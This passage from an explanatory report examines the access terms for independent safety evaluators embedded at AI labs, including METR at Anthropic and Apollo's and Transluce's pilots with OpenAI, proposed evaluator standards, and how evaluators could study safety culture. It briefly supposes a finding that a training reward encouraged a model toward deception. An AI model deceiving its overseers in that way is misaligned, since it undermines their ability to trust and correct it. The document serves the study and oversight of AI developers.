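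METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic had stronger disclosure rules but lost more of its evidence. METR began it two months before the October announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

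Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable because the best evidence about what speeds up AI research would also help anyone trying to do it faster. It would be a poor reason to redact most evidence about safety culture, since a competitor would gain little from learning, for example, how often Anthropic's engineers dismissed a monitoring alert. If a company gave the same reason for removing that figure, readers should be much more suspicious.

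Readers may also have lost less to the redactions than it seems. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might still have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevented them from trying. METR could not describe some of the removed material clearly without revealing it. In its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, by contrast, METR could describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

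Anthropic might have had to leave more of this evidence in under the narrower categories announced in October, depending on how it interprets them. A category such as "information about model designs" could cover a few technical details or almost anything about how the company trains a model.

### Proposed standards

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) within a week of Altman's pledge. They set five conditions:

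1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should host several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods and terms, have direct contact with the company's board, and face only limited redactions.
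4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and evaluators should be able to count on their funding.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

The fifth condition removes much of the vagueness in the September promises by specifying that evaluators should be compared with senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments. The third condition allows redactions to protect intellectual property, a broad category in an AI company, but requires them to be limited in time. A time limit would have been useful in the research-speed assessment, since details that help a competitor in November 2026 may be useless two years later.

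Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, but two months later Transluce accepted terms that did not meet the letter's conditions. Apollo has also said that OpenAI's terms fell short of its own standards, according to EconoTimes. Evaluators who accept weak terms give the company less reason to improve them, but if they had all refused, outsiders would have learned nothing from OpenAI's pilots. Accepting the terms and publishing their faults is a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, but it would be harder to defend if the same restrictions remained a year later.

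Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. The claim then determines what evidence the evaluator needs, so a company cannot easily satisfy the evaluator with plenty of access to unimportant material. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings do not influence decisions about developing models.

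With this approach, evaluators may miss anything outside the listed claims. Apollo's four claims are all about models, yet Apollo argues that how a company handles a model, including its rules, safeguards and working habits, can affect the risk as much as the model does. A developer could add claims about its organisation, but "We have a strong safety culture" would be too vague to test. A more specific claim, such as "No manager has overruled a monitoring alert without giving written reasons," could be checked against the records.

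Charnock and colleagues recommend something between these two proposals, combining broad access with a short list of starting topics. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which help readers interpret a report with mixed evidence. For example, Apollo might establish from training records that a reward encouraged deception, but rely on OpenAI's attestation about how staff responded. Readers should have less confidence in the second finding than in the first.

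According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the priorities OpenAI published in September include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security weakness that attackers could exploit. But if the report describes only the repaired system, readers will not learn how the company came to leave the problem there. Assessors could solve this by publishing the dates when they reported the problem, when the company accepted it and when the company fixed it. Readers could then credit the company for a quick repair.

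### Which terms would let an evaluator study culture

An evaluator trying to learn how a lab treats safety when it conflicts with other goals would need to attend some of the meetings where people make decisions, read the related messages, talk to staff without arranging it first, and stay long enough to see more than one decision. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions come closest to allowing the first three. They cover the systems, data and physical spaces that senior risk staff can use, which would probably include meetings and messages about risk. But the five conditions do not set a minimum stay. Apollo calls for persistent access, but mainly to check claims about models.

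The length of a visit should depend on how often the lab makes difficult decisions. Six weeks may pass without a launch, let alone one that somebody wants to delay. A four-month visit is more likely to include such a launch, but might include only one. An evaluator could make a short visit more useful by choosing three past launches and reconstructing each one from messages, test records and interviews. Staff could not change how they had already behaved, although they could still recall it selectively.

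OpenAI's November terms would make it difficult to check the company's account of a decision. The assessors have no access to internal messages, OpenAI approves most of their contacts, and Apollo needs an attestation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it. Any one of these restrictions might be manageable, but together they are harder to work around, because the messages that could confirm an engineer's story are also unavailable. The pilots could still produce good evidence about OpenAI's models and tests, but a favourable report should barely change an outsider's view of how the company's managers behave under pressure.

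Anthropic's October terms would allow much more of this work, since evaluators sit among the staff and use similar tools. METR has six people there and many technical questions to answer, so whether it does this work depends on how it spends its time. An evaluator trained in ethnography or accident investigation might notice more about the organisation than another machine learning researcher.

All of these arrangements also depend on the company's continued consent. OpenAI and Apollo were still arguing about the scope of the pilot weeks after announcing it, whereas a nuclear plant cannot renegotiate what a government inspector may see. The forum's signatories want conditions like theirs codified and enforced. Faisal reports that OpenAI resists publicly led oversight because it thinks the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models. Lawmakers could require access but have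 independent auditors do the evaluations instead of civil servants, as Illinois plans to do.

### Secrets, lawsuits and staff privacy

Deeper access carries risks. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Each additional person who can see a model's design is someone a spy could bribe or trick, and an evaluator may later join a competitor. OpenAI's protocols therefore include a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods.

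A company has a stronger reason to keep its training code secret than to withhold evidence about its culture. An evaluator can count the alerts staff dismissed, or measure how long they took to answer an objection, without knowing how the model works. Messages are harder to separate from technical secrets, because an engineer who objects to a launch will probably mention technical details. If the company removes those details before sharing the messages, it could remove the objection as well. It would be safer to let evaluators read the messages on the company's premises and take away only their own notes, after a check for secrets.

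Legal risk could make companies less candid. If an evaluator reports that managers ignored a warning, people harmed by the model could use the report in court. The company might then discourage staff from writing warnings down, which would make the lab less safe and leave the next evaluator with fewer records. Anthropic's exception for communications with lawyers is normal, but a company could abuse it by copying a lawyer into routine safety discussions. Evaluators could help reveal such abuse by reporting how many documents the company withheld on legal grounds and what those documents were about.

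An employee who told a friend in a private message that a launch was reckless did not agree to let an outsider read it. Evaluators could limit themselves to work channels and tell staff in advance what they will read. The forum's signatories accept redactions that protect individual privacy, but a company could cite privacy to remove a criticism that the employee wanted to make public. Before removing a remark for privacy reasons, the evaluator should therefore ask the person who made it, without identifying that person to the company.
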